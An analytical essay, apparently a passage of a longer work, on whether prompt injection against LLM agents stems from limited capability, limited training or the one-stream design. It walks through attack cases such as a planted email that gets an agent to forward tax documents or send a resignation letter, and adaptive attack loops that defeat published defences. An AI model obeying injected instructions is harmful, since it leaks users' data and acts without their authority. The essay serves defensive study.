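# Is prompt injection a capability deficit or a structural flaw? The evidence that would decide

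## Prompt injection and the two explanations of it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though they came from someone with no authority to direct it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, coined the term in September 2022. The potential harm grew as developers built agents, which use an LLM to act for a user by sending email, running code or clicking through web pages.

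An agent reads a lot of material that its user did not write. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a third party plants instructions in that material, and direct prompt injection when the user types them in. From here on, "prompt injection" alone means the indirect kind.

Researchers disagree about why prompt injection works. The capability-deficit hypothesis is that agents obey injected text because they are poor at judging where it came from and what the user wants, so more capable models will stop obeying it. The structural-flaw hypothesis is that agents obey it because instructions and data reach the model in one stream, so more capable models of the same design will remain exploitable. An intermediate view, the training-deficit hypothesis, is that models of the present design can learn to resist, but only through training aimed at these attacks, not through greater general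 capability.

### One agent and one email

Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise unread messages. The model receives the developer's system prompt, standing text that describes the model's purpose and its tools for reading, sending and forwarding messages, followed by the user's request. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it writes a request to use the reading tool. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and returns the text of the emails, which developers call a tool result.

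One of the emails is from a stranger and includes, among harmless lines, a sentence asking the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The attack fails if the model just writes a summary. But if the model writes a request to use the forwarding tool, the harness carries that out too, under the user's login, and sends the documents. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a bug in the mail program, because the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised account.

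The tax documents come from a hypothetical case in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser. The post also describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found. The attack planted an email in the user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

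At the moment of choice the model has a single sequence in front of it. An LLM reads tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far. Let *s* be the system prompt, *u* the user's message, *a* the model's request to read the mail and *d* the emails. The harness joins them end to end, and the model computes

p(next token | m₁ *s* m₂ *u* m₃ *a* m₄ *d* m₅)

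where each m is a role marker that shows whose text follows, the last one opening the model's own next turn. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, describe these markers as special tokens that let the model tell message types apart. But the markers are tokens too. They sit in the sequence with everything else and affect the output by the same route. The standard design has no second input for commands, and no part of the computation that handles *s* but never sees *d*.

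Separate fields in a programming interface do not guarantee that a model will treat instructions and untrusted input differently, because the model still receives both as one sequence. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, asked vendors for an interface with one parameter for instructions and another, treated independently, for untrusted input. In August 2024 he added a note that most vendors now offered a system prompt, which looks like such a separation, but that it had not proved fully reliable.

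Any extra weight a model gives to the system prompt is learned. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on attacks against harnesses, traces this weighting to two sources. Providers deliberately train models to rank system and user text above tool output. Ordinary training data has a similar effect, because in logs of chats and agent runs the model almost always does what the system prompt asks. The paper concludes that correct labelling becomes a security requirement, because models trust text with a privileged label and some attackers forge the labels.

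### The confused deputy

Security engineers named this situation the "confused deputy" problem decades before LLMs. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user wasn't allowed to write to the file, but the compiler was, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

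Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate. An email agent is in the same position because it holds the user's authority over the mailbox and reads text from strangers, while the mail server checks only the agent's login.

Hardy considered the obvious patches and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write to that directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse that one file name, but other files were sensitive too, and more would be added. He instead changed the system around the compiler, which stayed as simple as before. Whoever wants a file written hands over a key that both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. Hardy called these keys capabilities, a different sense of the word from the one used in AI, where a capability is something a model can do.

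Unlike a 1970s compiler, which could not have considered whether this user ought to be overwriting the bills, an LLM can read an email and recognise that its author is not the user, and that a user who wants a summary does not want their tax records sent to a stranger. People who expect better models to solve prompt injection are relying on that ability.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system message outranks the user's message and both outrank anything in a tool result. They compared models without this training to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

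A model that never followed instructions in low-ranking text would be of little use, so Wallace and colleagues distinguish aligned instructions, which serve the same goal as the higher-ranking ones, from misaligned instructions, which oppose that goal or are unrelated to it. On a web page, a "click here" link to the basketball score the user asked for is an aligned instruction. A request for the user's chat history is misaligned, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. They generated conversations with planted instructions and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen them. For web browsing and other tools, they simplified by treating every instruction as misaligned.

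The difference between the two kinds is therefore one of meaning, not syntax. A database can distinguish a command from a value by its position, but whether "click here" serves the user depends on what the user wanted.

Developers of later hierarchies have also diagnosed a structural flaw and tried to fix it by training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies the uniform treatment of all input as the structural cause of prompt injection, and proposes training five levels of privilege into the model, with heavier penalties for worse violations. One can fully accept the one-stream account and still think that training will be enough. The camps disagree about whether a learned preference can ever substitute for an enforced boundary.

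### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it is possible only because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

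In a typical jailbreak the user is the attacker, trying to get something the model's maker has forbidden, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, points out that a jailbreaker wants severely unsafe output, while the goal of an injection can be any behaviour the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. That makes injections harder to test for, since no single grader covers every goal an attacker might have. It also means that a model can be excellent at refusing harmful requests and still forward a user's tax documents at an attacker's request, because forwarding a document is harmless when the right person asks for it.

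### Who holds which explanation

Willison's 2022 essay is an early statement of the structural explanation. He objected to the proposal to catch injections with a second model that screens the input or output, because that model reads the same hostile text and the attacker can give it instructions too. His main argument was that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He called combining instructions with untrusted input the "original sin" and wanted an enforced separation between them. He also wrote that he hoped he was wrong, and that 95% might be enough for some applications. By June 2026, Willison (2026) accepted that the laboratories' training did seem to make these attacks much harder, but he still advised against any deployment in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

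In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared prompt injection to a weakness in the old telephone network. In the 1960s, a caller who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, moved control to a separate channel. Schneier argued that LLMs mix data and commands in the same way, but that nobody knows how to separate them, since a model's usefulness depends on letting what it reads change what it does. He expected piecemeal defences for now, but he also expected that a researcher would one day find a way to separate the two, so his claim is about the present design of LLMs and not about AI in general.

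The fullest official statement of the structural explanation is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It disputes the comparison with SQL injection, which Willison and Schneier had both used. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field such as a web form, and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text separately so that the database can never run the text. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent fix because they don't distinguish data from instructions internally; there is "only ever 'next token'". He describes training models to favour instructions as one attempt to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable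 deputy", in contrast to a classical confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, which engineers can repair. He is more cautious in his prediction, saying it is "very possible" that no one will ever fully stop these attacks.

In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common vulnerabilities guide many developers, ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running. It told developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's broad definition also includes direct injection. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone, and attributes the low count to teams' efforts at defence.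 Better models would also produce a low count, so the incident record is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell take a more conditional position in their work on "role confusion", which Willison discussed in June 2026. They expect a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless LLMs acquire a genuine perception of who is speaking, and they leave open whether LLMs can.

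Named defenders of the capability-deficit hypothesis in its pure form are harder to find, but the intuition behind it is common. In the comments under Schneier's essay, one reader wrote that a good human assistant who got such an email would at worst ask for confirmation, and more likely would report it to the company's security staff. A human assistant also reads the boss's notes and strangers' letters with the same eyes, so a shared channel cannot fully explain the failure. Schneier, answering another reader who had compared AI assistants with humans, said it also matters whether AI assistants make the same kinds of mistakes as people, whose mistakes we have had millennia to get used to.

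OpenAI wants to build an agent that users can trust as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", but it says in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and likens it to the scams and social engineering that people face online. This comparison implies a failure of judgement, which can improve for a long time without becoming perfect. Seven months later, OpenAI was more hopeful. *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models in self-play, and describes the result as the start of a "flywheel" in which today's models make tomorrow's more robust, so that safety can grow alongside capability. This position is closest to the training-deficit hypothesis because OpenAI credits the gains to attacks generated for training, though it still plans layered safeguards and monitoring.

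Anthropic made the boldest claims after releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's view that the model is nearly immune inside the company's own software. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". But the perfect browser result that The Decoder cites holds only with Auto Mode on. Auto Mode adds two safeguards that scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions before they run, so the result is weaker evidence about the model itself than the headline suggests.

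### Waiting or restricting

Anyone who deploys an agent can either wait for better models or limit what the agent can do. David C relays a simple rule for limiting it from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Once the email agent has opened the stranger's message, it may do only what the stranger could have done. It can finish the summary but cannot forward the tax documents. It also cannot answer the rest of the user's mail, which may be why the user wanted an agent.

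The two camps give nearly the same advice for today. OpenAI tells users of its browser agent to keep it logged out of accounts it does not need, to check its requests for confirmation, and to give it narrow tasks. The camps disagree about how long such limits should last. If the trouble lies in ability or training, developers can relax the limits with each better model, and the money should go to training and automated attackers. If it lies in the design, the limits have to stay until the design changes, and the money should go to permissions, monitoring and containment. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) plan for the second case in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They treat the injection as only the first step of an attack that goes on to gain privileges, persist and spread, so defenders can also stop it at later steps.

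If developers restrict agents needlessly, the agents will be less useful than they could safely be. The opposite mistake is to wait for better models to fix a structural flaw, and David C cites SQL injection as a precedent. Engineers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose builders had not allowed for it, and safe defaults came after a decade of breaches. Developers are already choosing between these risks. In August 2026, Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. Willison read the evidence Anthropic published with the change, asked for more independent confirmation, and decided to keep working on agents that have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

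## What each explanation predicts

A new model that resists nearly every known injection fits both explanations, because greater capability may have solved the problem or an untried attack may still exploit the design. To make the dispute testable, each side has to predict how often attacks should succeed and how much effort they should take.

### A weak and a strong structural claim

The weak version of the structural-flaw hypothesis is that some successful injection exists for any model of the present design. The strong version is that, however capable models become, attackers with realistic resources can find such an injection, and it will work often enough to matter.

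Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the attacker's problem as a search for the text *x* with the best chance of success:

max over *x* of Pr(attack succeeds given *x*)

The weak claim, that this maximum never falls to zero, is almost certainly true, but we learn very little from it. An LLM normally gives every token some probability above zero, so there is a tiny chance that the email agent will forward the tax documents even if nobody asked. Requiring a 50% chance of success hardly makes the claim easier to refute, because nobody can check every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token texts.

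The strong claim has to specify the attacker's budget. Let S(B) be the attack success rate (ASR) of the best attacker with budget B, where ASR is the share of scenarios in which the attacker achieves the goal. The strong claim is that S(B) has a failure floor, meaning that for some realistic B, it stays above a rate high enough to matter, regardless of how capable the defending model is.

The weak claim can hold even as attacks die out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in a million candidate injections works on this year's model, one in a billion on next year's and one in a trillion on the model after that. All three models still have an astronomical number of working injections, but an attacker who tries 1,000 candidates at random has about a 0.1% chance against the first, 0.0001% against the second and 0.0000001% against the third. Real attackers do far better than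 random search because they reuse tricks and learn from failures, but it is unclear whether their skill will improve fast enough to keep finding working injections as these become rarer. Cryptographers accept a similar weak claim about modern ciphers, which anyone could break by trying every key, because the search would take too much computation to be practical.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists several factors that determine whether an attack is within an attacker's means: the number of prompts, the number of conversation turns, the running time and the difficulty of writing the malicious text. The success rate that matters depends on the scale of the attack. An injection that works on 0.01% of agents is of little use against one company, but a criminal who emails it to a million inboxes gets a hundred victims.

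Much of the public pessimism about prompt injection implies only the weak claim. OpenAI's remark that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved would still be true if attacks became a billion times harder. Willison makes a version of the strong claim when he objects to 99% defences, because he assumes that attackers will find the remaining 1%. Damianakis and Psounis also lean towards the strong claim when they call prompt injection "in any practical sense, not solvable, only containable".

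### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers offer proofs that LLMs, or the defences around them, must remain open to attack. An early one is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone prompts the model. Training shrinks α, but the theorem assumes that it stays above zero. It also assumes that the two parts write differently enough for a sentence in the bad part's style to count as evidence that the bad part is speaking. Each such sentence typically multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. After *n* sentences the odds have grown from roughly α to roughly α·e^(β*n*). The exact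 result is that a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad part's.

By this measure, training achieves little. Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 for Llama models, and β at 5 to 20. If β is 10, cutting α, the weight of the bad part, a thousandfold lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by less than one sentence. A protective system prompt also only makes the attacker write more, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length.

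But the theorem limits how long the prompt needs to be, not how much work it takes to find. Wolf and colleagues sampled their prompts from a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly, and an attacker may have no such copy of a commercial model. The theorem also assumes that part of the model behaves badly in every context, whereas forwarding a document is bad only if the wrong person asked for it. Applying the result to prompt injection therefore requires assuming that part of the model obeys strangers in every context. Wolf and colleagues tested other behaviours, such as agreeableness.

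Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, present what they believe is the first impossibility theorem specific to prompt injection. It concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same control decisions, with exactly the same probabilities, for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing. Control decisions include whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory.

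Their argument starts from the model's internal representations of text. If trusted and untrusted text can produce the same representation, no reader of the representation can always tell who wrote it. When both sources are equally likely, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 for distributions that never overlap and 0 for identical ones. Pant and colleagues then observe that untrusted text feeds into the computation behind every control decision, as it must if the model is to be useful. Finally, training can cover only finitely many wordings of a message that has unlimited rewordings, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

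The argument shows that finite training gives no guarantee, but not that any particular model fails. The last step of the proof concludes that a model decides wrongly on any wording where the right decision isn't guaranteed, which the premises do not support. Requiring a model's chance of refusing to be the same for every wording is also an odd stand-in for security. A model that obeyed the tax-document email however it was worded would meet this requirement, while a model whose chance of refusing moved from 99.98% to 99.99% with the wording would violate it.

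Pant and colleagues prove a bound that includes the attacker's budget. They expect trusted and hostile text to become harder to tell apart as that budget grows, but they call this an empirical expectation and do not prove it. They also exempt systems that enforce separation by construction, such as those where software outside the model authorises every tool call.

For systems of that exempt kind, there is also a proof in the other direction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an agent is secure, however its model behaves, if the harness permanently revokes the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The guarantee covers injections that trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. It excludes, for example, a model that looks at a secret to decide when to obey. The agent loses the same usefulness as it would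 under the privilege-dropping rule that David C relayed.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can make every output safe if similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and a safe prompt can be changed gradually into an unsafe one. Because the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, by continuity it must also leave the prompt at the edge of safety unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues concede that the result is "true but harmless" if the model's behaviour at the edge is benign. Under stronger assumptions they prove that a whole region stays unsafe, but the region may be tiny, and the proof does not show how long an attacker would need to find it. They state that their results do not rule out training or a change of architecture. In their data,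 GPT-5-Mini never crossed the danger threshold, so the theorem did not apply to it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a similar result for filters that try to detect adversarial prompts. It constructs a model and a generator of adversarial prompts for which detection is computationally intractable. The intractable task is the defender's, and the theorem applies to external filters, not to the robustness of the model itself.

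*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures, in bits, how much an attacker learns from each visible response about whether the attack is succeeding. It finds that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to that leakage. The experiments cover jailbreaks, system prompt extraction and the relearning of removed knowledge. In indirect injection the attacker may see much less. Someone who plants an email often never learns what the agent did with it, unless they can rehearse on an agent of their own. The number of queries an attack takes therefore depends on the attacker's feedback as well as on the model. None of these theorems sets a minimum ASR for attackers with realistic resources.

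### When obeying the email is the task

If the user says "do what this email asks", the agent has to follow instructions in the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open research question. It adds that a more nuanced policy has to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which to follow.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this situation will become common as agents take on longer tasks. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The difficulty is knowing whether the department head really approved the refund, not that the email contains an instruction. A defence that cuts off all influence from the email would ignore a genuine approval too.

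They also built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, the first version claims that company policy has already authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says that an automated reply would be fine. The agent should reply to both emails if the user told it to confirm receipt, and to neither if the user asked only for a summary. A filter that reads only the email therefore cannot determine whether the agent should reply.

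Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a theorem about such cases. Two situations look identical to the agent after all the checks it can make, but the action is appropriate in one, and an attacker has faked the other. The agent must take the action with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates sum to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

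The proof does not mention tokens or language models, so it applies equally to a human secretary and to a machine with perfectly separate channels for instructions and data. Better verification, such as confirming the approval with the department head, lets the agent tell the two situations apart, and the theorem then no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that every deployment contains such pairs of indistinguishable situations. They treat the attacker's resources as an assumption, so the theorem does not bound the resources an attack requires.

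These cases make a failure rate above zero hard to interpret, because even a perfectly capable agent or one with a new architecture would make mistakes on them. A fair test of the hypotheses should therefore use scenarios in which a careful person with the same information would know what to do.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built scenarios of this kind at Google DeepMind, in which the attacker aims to trigger a random tool call from a field unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the injection asks the agent to log someone's vital signs. No reasonable reading of the user's wishes includes that. The action is also usually harmless, so a model cannot pass just by recognising danger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* instead handles legitimate disclosure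 by comparison with a reference agent, and counts an injected leak as a breach only if the reference agent could not have produced it.

### Five observations

The training-deficit hypothesis needs its own predictions because it is hard to distinguish from the capability-deficit hypothesis by comparing ordinary model releases. A new model is usually both more capable and better trained than the last one.

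The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for unambiguous scenarios, taking the structural claim in its strong form. In the table, the resistant fraction is the share of scenarios that a given attacker never breaks, however many attempts they make. An attack class is a group of injections that use the same technique, whatever their wording. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, sort injections into six broad mechanisms, such as faking the source of a text or giving the model a reason to comply.

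| Observation | Capability deficit | Training deficit | Structural flaw (strong claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against effort | In abler models the curve levels off early, and the resistant fraction grows towards 100% | The curve levels off for familiar techniques and rises again when the attacker changes technique | The curve keeps rising within an affordable budget, and the resistant fraction stays well below 100% |
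| Transfer to new attack classes | Robustness carries over, because the model understands who is speaking | Robustness carries over only as far as the training was varied; retraining makes new classes scarcer | New classes keep working, and retraining does not exhaust the supply |
| Curves across model capability, with the same attacker | ASR falls towards zero without targeted training | ASR follows the amount and quality of targeted training; capability alone changes little | ASR may fall at first but flattens at a failure floor |
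| Kind of failure in the ablest models | Hard judgement calls that might also fool a careful person | Gaps in the training, such as an unfamiliar tool, format or language | Confusion about the source of text, even when the model can identify the injection if asked |
| New architecture at fixed capability | Little change | Little change beyond what more training of the old design would achieve | A large fall in ASR, including for attacks absent from training |

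Some rows separate only some of the hypotheses. A curve that stays flat as capability increases counts against the capability-deficit hypothesis but is consistent with the other two. A successful attack from a new class also fits both of those, at least at first. They differ in what they predict after several rounds of retraining. If the problem was only in the training, attackers should find it harder to discover new classes.

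The shape of the effort curve also depends on the attacker. A curve may level off because the model is robust or because the attacker has run out of new attacks to try. Kurakin and colleagues report that a more capable attacker succeeded against models that had looked robust. A resistant fraction therefore applies only to the attacker and model that were tested.

Changing the architecture comes closest to a direct test of the structural explanation, because it alters the supposed cause without changing the model's ability. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such change. An LLM turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has a different embedding depending on whether it arrived as an instruction or as data. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem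 calls for. But they also argue that a token can affect a model's decision even when the model can identify where it came from. ASIDE marks tokens as data but doesn't stop them from affecting decisions. So if ASIDE failed to help, a defender of the structural explanation could fairly reply that the separation was incomplete.

### How much one finding should count

A finding supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this:

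LR = Pr(finding if hypothesis 1 is true) / Pr(finding if hypothesis 2 is true)

The odds one should give the hypotheses after a finding are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however dramatic the finding looks.

The probabilities in the next table are invented to show the method and are not estimates.

| Finding (invented probabilities) | Capability deficit | Training deficit | Structural flaw |
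|---|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks a new model within a month of its release | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| With a fixed attack budget, ASR stays above 5% across three increasingly capable models with the same targeted training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For someone who starts with even odds between a structural flaw and a capability deficit, a report that researchers have broken another model has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. It raises the probability of a structural flaw from 50% to 51%. Ten independent reports would raise it to 60%, but the reports are not independent, because attackers reuse each other's methods. The reports shift the odds so little because people on both sides expect them. Many skilled attackers try every new release, and even people who think that better models will resist prompt injection think that today's models are not yet good enough.

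If a month of serious attempts failed to break a model, that would be stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio would be 0.01/0.05, or one to five, and the probability of a structural flaw would drop to about 17%.

The second finding is six times as likely under a structural flaw as under a capability deficit, which raises the same person's confidence in a structural flaw from 50% to 86%. It is equally likely under a structural flaw and a training deficit. All three models had the same targeted training, so a training deficit would also predict a flat ASR. Distinguishing those two explanations would require a different experiment, such as one with more varied training or a new architecture.

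### How each side could protect its claim

Defenders of the structural explanation can make it unfalsifiable by switching from the strong claim to the weak one. When the attack success rate falls, they can say that someone will break the model eventually, which no finite test can disprove. They can also attribute every successful defense to something outside the model. This is sometimes fair, as with Anthropic's browser result for Opus 5, which depended on Auto Mode's extra safeguards. But if they classify any model that resists injection as a new design, no model of the old design can ever be evidence against them.

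Defenders of the capability explanation can easily avoid refutation by answering every failure with "not capable enough yet". Less obviously, they can include resistance to injection in the definition of capability, so that any model that gets fooled is by definition not very capable. To avoid this circular definition, researchers have to measure capability with tests that contain no injections, such as mathematics or programming problems.

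The training-deficit hypothesis may be the easiest of the three to fit to any result, because its defenders can attribute any failure to a gap in the training data and any success to good coverage. It becomes testable if developers record which attack classes they trained on before anyone tests the model on other classes.

Each side can avoid these escapes by stating numerical predictions in advance. A defender of the strong structural claim might predict that, until the end of 2028, an attacker with $10,000 and no access to the model's weights will break at least 5% of unambiguous scenarios on every model that reads instructions and data in one stream. A defender of the capability-deficit hypothesis might predict that the same attacker will break fewer than 0.1% on any model that scores above a specified level on ordinary ability tests, even without training aimed at injection. Both would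 be wrong if the attacker's success rate fell below 0.1% on some models, but only after such training.

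## How success rates change with the attacker's effort

The previous section's predictions specify an attack budget because a success rate means little without one. Published tests range from one attempt per scenario to hundreds, and some attackers learn from each failure while others work through a fixed list of attacks. Simple arithmetic shows which of these success rates are comparable.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

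Suppose an attacker keeps sending emails to the agent that holds the tax documents. Each email has the same probability *p* of getting the agent to forward them, whatever happened to the earlier emails. One email fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* emails in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

ASR@k is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within *k* attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, ASR@k is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. The curve rises almost in a straight line at first, then flattens as fewer unbroken scenarios remain. It eventually approaches 100% however small *p* is, which is why Willison objects to defences that work 99% of the time.

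In practice *p* differs between scenarios. An agent may be easy to fool about a calendar invitation and impossible to fool about a bank transfer. If scenario *i* has its own probability *pᵢ*, the formula becomes

ASR@k = 1 − average over all scenarios of (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

Attacks never succeed in a scenario with *pᵢ* = 0. If such scenarios make up a fraction *r* of the total, called the resistant fraction, the curve levels off at 1 − *r*.

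The table compares three invented sets of 100 scenarios. In each set, an attacker with one attempt per scenario breaks 1% of them on average.

| Attempts per scenario | All 100 have *p* = 1% | 10 have *p* = 10%, 90 have *p* = 0 | 10 have *p* = 9.1%, 90 have *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10.0% | 66.9% |

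The last two columns are nearly the same at 10 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the attacker has still broken only 10% of the scenarios in one set but two thirds of those in the other. A flat success rate is therefore evidence of a resistant fraction only up to the number of attempts tested, since a scenario that breaks once in 1,000 attempts looks resistant until someone makes about that many.

Some curves never level off but rise so slowly that they seem to. Suppose *p* follows a beta distribution, a standard model for unknown probabilities, and is close to zero in many scenarios. The unbroken share then shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*a*), where a smaller *a* means more scenarios with *p* near zero. If *a* is 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by only about a fifth. This looks like a plateau on an ordinary graph, but the rise is visible on a graph with a logarithmic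 horizontal axis.

So far each attempt has been independent of the last. For an attacker who learns, let *hⱼ* be the share of still-unbroken scenarios that break on attempt *j*. Then

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *hₖ*)

Learning raises *h* over time. But the easy scenarios break first, and the harder ones that remain lower *h*. The shape of a measured curve depends on which effect is stronger.

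### Levelling off and failure floors

A success rate that levels off as the number of attempts grows favours the defender, because some scenarios stay safe however often this attacker tries. A failure floor is also a flat line on a graph, but the horizontal axis is the capability of the defending model. It favours the attacker, because attacks keep succeeding at that rate as models become more capable.

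Suppose that the attack success rate levels off at 40%, 12% and 3% for three successive models facing the same attacker. The plateau drops with each model, so there is no sign of a failure floor. Plateaus of 40%, 12% and 12% would suggest a floor, even though the newest model would resist the attacker in 88% of scenarios no matter how long the attacker kept trying. A single model's curve cannot establish a failure floor, whatever its shape.

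### What a score of zero allows

Suppose that an attacker fails in all 129 scenarios of a test. If the true success rate were *p* and the scenarios were independent, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)^129. Statisticians usually take the highest *p* that still gives this result at least a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

A perfect score on 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true attack success rate as high as 2.3%. Dividing three by the number of scenarios approximates this upper limit.

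The capability-deficit prediction in the previous section was a success rate below 0.1%. Supporting that figure at the same confidence would require about 3,000 independent scenarios without a single successful attack. Repeating the 129 scenarios 25 times would not be enough, because repetition gives more information about those scenarios but none about others. Similar scenarios also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 129 were close variants of 20 basic situations, the upper bound on the success rate could be as high as 14%.

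The bound allows for bad luck in the choice of scenarios, but not for a better attacker.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Papers that propose a defence often test it with static attacks, which are fixed injections written without feedback from the model. An adaptive attacker watches how the model responds and revises the injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on twelve published defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the twelve were mainly defences against jailbreaks.

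Nasr and colleagues' attacks all use a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, runs them against the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better candidates. In one version, an LLM mutates earlier candidates. In another, reinforcement learning updates the attacking model itself. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

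AgentDojo is a benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as email and banking. Two of the defences tested on it alter the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The standard static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

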